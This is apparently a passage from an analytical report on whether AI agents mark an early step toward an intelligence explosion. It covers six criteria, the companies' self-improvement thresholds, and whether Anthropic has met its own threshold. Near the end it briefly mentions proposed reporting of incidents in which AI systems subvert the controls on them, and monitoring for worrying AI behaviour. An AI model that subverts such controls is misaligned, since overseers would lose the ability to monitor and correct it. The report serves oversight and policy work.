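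Kokotajlo and Erdil also made nearer-term predictions, for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated that year. Suppose the chance of this is 55% on Kokotajlo's view and 5% on the slower view. Someone who began evenly divided between the two views should put 92% on Kokotajlo's if it happens, and still 32% if it does not.

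## Criteria for telling an early step from ordinary progress

No agreed test separates the start of an intelligence explosion from ordinary progress in AI. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to watch for the onset, call defining it "tricky" and leave the definition to future work. People who disagree about agents can still state their predictions in advance. Ordinary progress here means that AI keeps improving at about the pace that more staff, compute and data would bring, with agents as one more useful tool.

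An observation helps tell an early step from ordinary progress only if it is much more likely on one view than on the other. For example, AI now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but this is weak evidence for either view because something like it would be expected by now on both. Six other kinds of observation distinguish the views better, though each can mislead.

### Research done without people

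If agents are ordinary progress, AI's share of research should rise and then level off as people move on to the work that is left. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, set a precedent decades ago when they took over nearly all the writing of those instructions and programmers went on to write larger programs. If agents are an early step towards the singularity, the human share should keep shrinking until people make hardly any of the decisions about what to try next.

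The share of research work left to people is more informative than the share AI has automated. If AI did its part of a fixed list of tasks instantly, research would take only as long as the human part. Going from 90% to 95% automation would then double the speed of research, just as going from zero to 50% would, because both halve the work left for people.

The best public figure for the automation of AI research is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. If the list of tasks stayed fixed, automating 26% of the work could make research at most 1.35 times as fast, which is less than the speedup METR thinks AI has contributed. One likely reason for the gap is that the 26% figure leaves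 out AI's help with work that people lead.

A low share can also understate what AI can do, since a company may keep people involved for legal or safety reasons. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish research that AI could do as well and as cheaply as people from research that it actually does. METR noted in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that progress could accelerate a lot before full automation. Full automation does not guarantee a runaway either, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. A more direct measure would compare how much research slows during a week without the agents and a week without the staff.

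### A pace that staff and compute do not explain

In ordinary growth, the pace of progress follows the inputs. If agents are driving the research, changes in inputs will not fully explain any speed-up, and the unexplained part should grow as models improve.

Analysts estimate AI's contribution by dividing out the speed-up that other inputs explain. Suppose a company has 1.5 times the labour and twice the experimental compute that its earlier trend predicted. Under the formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, the extra inputs alone make software progress 1.5^0.55 × 2^0.45, or about 1.7 times, as fast. If software progress has doubled in speed, AI can account for only the remaining factor of about 1.2.

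The remainder also includes the effects of any causes that nobody measured. One may be the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to their arrival.

Later data should help separate the causes. If Anthropic sped up because it caught up on reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suggests, its index should keep rising at about 29 points a year or more slowly. If AI is the main cause, better models should push the rate above 29 points a year during 2027, unless ideas get harder to find just as quickly. Analysts will need to include unreleased models because, according to Mowshowitz, adding Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold.

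### Acceleration with the inputs held fixed

A stricter test is whether progress would keep accelerating if staff and compute stopped growing. Ordinary progress would slow down, because ideas get harder to find. In the baseline model of Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have two effects that are added together. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI a better researcher.

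Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further progress by 0.4% through each of the two effects. The total of 0.8% is below 1%, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 13%. If the second effect rises to 0.7%, the total is 1.1%, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%.

No company will freeze its hiring and chip purchases to test whether acceleration would sustain itself. A delayed data centre might provide a natural experiment if it left researchers with better agents but no new compute. Efficiency has recently doubled every seven or eight months, so the delay would have to last most of a year to distinguish a 13% fall from a 7% rise. Current estimates, made by multiplying elasticities, are that each index point raises research effort by 9%, while self-sustaining acceleration requires 15%.

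A loop that fails this test can still be an early step, since agents may help cause a transition that also needs more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the elasticities can change, so acceleration that sustains itself today could stop doing so later.

### Generation time

If progress is ordinary, training runs, experiments and chip deliveries set the schedule, and each generation of models takes about as long to develop as the last. An early step should shorten this time without shrinking the gain from each generation. Shorter development times alone don't show faster progress, because a company that releases a 2-point improvement every two months instead of a 6-point improvement every six months still gains 12 points a year.

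The right measurement is the time between when a model starts helping with research and when its improved successor does. Release dates are a poor substitute. If two teams each take six months to develop a model and alternate their releases, the public sees a new model every three months, even though neither team has become faster. METR has seen the dates when Anthropic's models became available to most employees, but AI companies don't regularly publish such dates.

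### From checkable tasks to broad abilities

Under ordinary progress, AI can achieve impressive results in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked, while its other skills improve slowly, because developers have to collect data and build training tasks for each new field. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, those other skills should start to catch up, including in fields that nobody specifically trained it for.

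Comparing time horizons on different kinds of work is one way to track whether AI skill is spreading. Redwood Research estimates that the horizon on easy-to-check software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. If that ratio fell to 10 and then to 5 while both horizons grew, skill would be spreading, but if it rose, AI would be improving faster on the work that is easiest to score. METR's newer, more open-ended tasks could support such comparisons.

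Developers can make an AI's skills seem to spread to new fields more spontaneously than they do by paying for training material in whatever field the next test covers. A lack of spread doesn't prove that no self-improvement loop exists, because the loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. A singularity in Vinge's sense would eventually require broader skills.

### Effects outside AI companies

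A transition that had spread to the whole economy would appear in output, employment and the price of compute. Under ordinary growth, all three would be expected to change gradually.

AI can have large economic effects without a feedback loop. If it stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still spend years finding uses for the models they have, and many jobs could disappear in the process. A loop can also begin inside a few companies while its effects on the wider economy are still small. National statistics are therefore better at showing how far a transition has gone than whether it has started.

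Totals can also be misleading, as Todd found with AI revenue. If one company has 80% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has 20% and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

### The six criteria together

| Criterion | Ordinary growth | Early step | How it can mislead | Reading in December 2026 |
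|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research without people | AI's share levels off | Human share keeps shrinking | Full automation need not cause a runaway | 26% led by Claude at Anthropic in August, as rated by Anthropic's models |
| Pace beyond staff and compute | Pace follows inputs | Unexplained part grows with better models | New training methods look the same | Pace at Anthropic about doubled; the cause is disputed |
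| Acceleration with fixed inputs | Progress slows | Progress keeps accelerating | Too strict, and a pass may not last | Probably not yet |
| Generation time | Roughly constant | Falls, with equal gains each time | Overlapping projects shorten the gap between releases | Too little public data |
| Spread to broad abilities | Slow and field by field | Lag shrinks, even in untrained fields | The loop may need only narrow skills | Mixed, with large gaps |
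| Effects outside | Gradual | Large, but possibly late | Existing models can cause upheaval without a loop | Small in output and jobs |

Of the six criteria, only an unexplained rise in pace has both a positive reading and outside scrutiny. It would be much stronger evidence of an early step if the rise continued through several more models while generation times fell, because a one-off change in training methods would not be expected to produce both.

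### Thresholds that companies have written down

Companies have had to choose more definite criteria for their own safety policies. The most precise is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July and that Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress and has several conditions:

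- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI.
- The pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen over an extended period without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute.
- Continuing the trend seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

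The policy distinguishes this from a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would normally affect the pace less. The criterion is also recent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that has substantially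 accelerated AI progress and another for AI that can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

| Company | Threshold based on pace | Threshold based on what AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of AI | Replace all research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Superhuman research scientist |
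| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than in the past | Automate any team that works on improving AI |

A company whose progress had doubled because of AI could meet Anthropic's standard while moving at less than half the speed OpenAI's requires. Whether it met Google DeepMind's standard would depend on what counts as "substantial". The companies chose these thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, not to test for a singularity. For deciding on safeguards, a premature warning is better than a late one.

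### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

According to Zinner, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks. On 2 November, it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and the next day Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's testing, that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a new version of the filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

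The last two statements are compatible because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy also allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it only expects, so its determination is weaker evidence than it appears that progress has already doubled. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's assessment. Companies use such filings to warn investors of anything that might later harm the company, which gives Anthropic a further reason to declare a threshold met early.

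Much of the remaining dispute depends on how one reads the threshold. METR's main analysis puts the pace at 1.9 times the earlier one, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the change to AI. The excess over the old pace is 0.9, so AI alone accounts for

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the old pace. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to reach 2.25 times. If AI's share is only 50%, close to the upper limit that Tadepalli calculates when research compute also grows, the total would have to reach 3.

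| Total pace compared with before | AI alone, at 80% of the excess | AI alone, at 50% of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.25 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.44 | 1.90 |

Anthropic's policy requires the total pace to have doubled, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. It does not require AI alone to double the pace, so the figure of 1.72 does not prove Cotra wrong. The central estimate of the total is just under double, and METR's overall judgement of "about twice" puts it at the threshold.

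The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either answer. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that progress has doubled (a true ratio above 2) is roughly 40%. The chance that AI alone has doubled it (a true ratio above 2.25) is about half that, roughly 20%. This rough calculation ignores the uncertainty about how to build the index.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, about 15 index points a year, while the policy refers to the *fastest* extended progress without much help from AI. If Anthropic had sustained 18 points a year for part of that period, the current rate of 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times the baseline.

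Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but so is the view that the doubling is not yet established. The disagreement matters little to whether agents are an early step, because the feedback loop works in much the same way at a factor of 1.9 as at 2.1. It does matter in practice for Anthropic, whose plans for this stage include recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems.

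### What a finite record cannot show

Ord warns that the returns a process has shown over a finite period cannot establish whether it will explode, meaning grow to infinity. That depends on its returns at every later level of capability, which nobody has observed.

Two hypothetical loops start out identical. In the first, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3. In the second, the exponent is 0.3 for the first doubling but falls by 0.05 with each later doubling, so each improvement adds less to the growth rate than the one before.

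| Doublings so far | Growth rate if the returns hold | Growth rate if the returns decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 times the start | 1.23 times the start |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 3.48 | 2.07 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 1.23 |

After two doublings, the two loops' growth rates differ by about 4%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. But one loop would reach infinity at a finite date if its returns held forever, while the other would never grow at much more than twice its original pace. Anthropic's doubling is compatible with either loop.

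A rising growth rate does not show that growth will reach infinity, because a feedback loop that advances in discrete steps can grow faster than exponentially at every stage without meeting the conditions of Ord's theorem. Curve fitting cannot show it either. Epoch AI compared how well several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, predicted data left out of the fit. Even if the hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, predicts best, that only shows that it describes the next few models well.

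These limits matter less for an intelligence explosion in the compression sense, which requires only a large but finite speed-up. The main obstacle to identifying one is delay. After three months, a model on the new trend is only 3.5 points above the old trend on Anthropic's index, and a single strong release can produce a difference of that size. Estimates from short periods are therefore unstable. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it estimated that its pace had risen 1.86-fold if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6, less than three months later.

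By the time a benchmark trend is clear, the research behind it is months old. Anthropic warned in an October filing that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared versions of the filing and found that, a week later, the company had added that this had already occurred. This delay is a good argument for letting a safety threshold depend on expectations, but it also means that outsiders need to see the forecasts to judge whether the company has applied the threshold properly.

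### The data that would help

Better evidence would mostly have to come from inside the companies. In March 2026, Chan and four other researchers proposed indicators of how far automation has gone and how it affects progress and oversight. The indicators include the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labour; how researchers divide their time; and incidents in which AI systems subvert the controls on them. A rising capital share would suggest that machines are replacing people in research, although it could also reflect a rise in chip prices. Time records would show whether people are moving from writing code to choosing experiments, or only to checking code.

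The incident reports matter because a company that automates its research has fewer people who could notice when something has gone wrong. They provide little evidence about whether research is accelerating.

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for data that correspond closely to three of the criteria. Growth in algorithmic efficiency would help to assess the unexplained part of the pace, and the division of research spending would help to assess whether acceleration could continue with fixed inputs. AI's share of technical advances would be a better measure of automation than its share of code, if the advances were weighted by importance. The dates on which each model began to help with research would provide the missing data on generation time.

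Much of this is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report it in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. They find that existing reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI in research poorly or do not specify which indicators to report. They also suggest placing auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants.

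Reports would also have to be frequent. If progress became ten times as fast, a company that reported quarterly would make two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, between reports.
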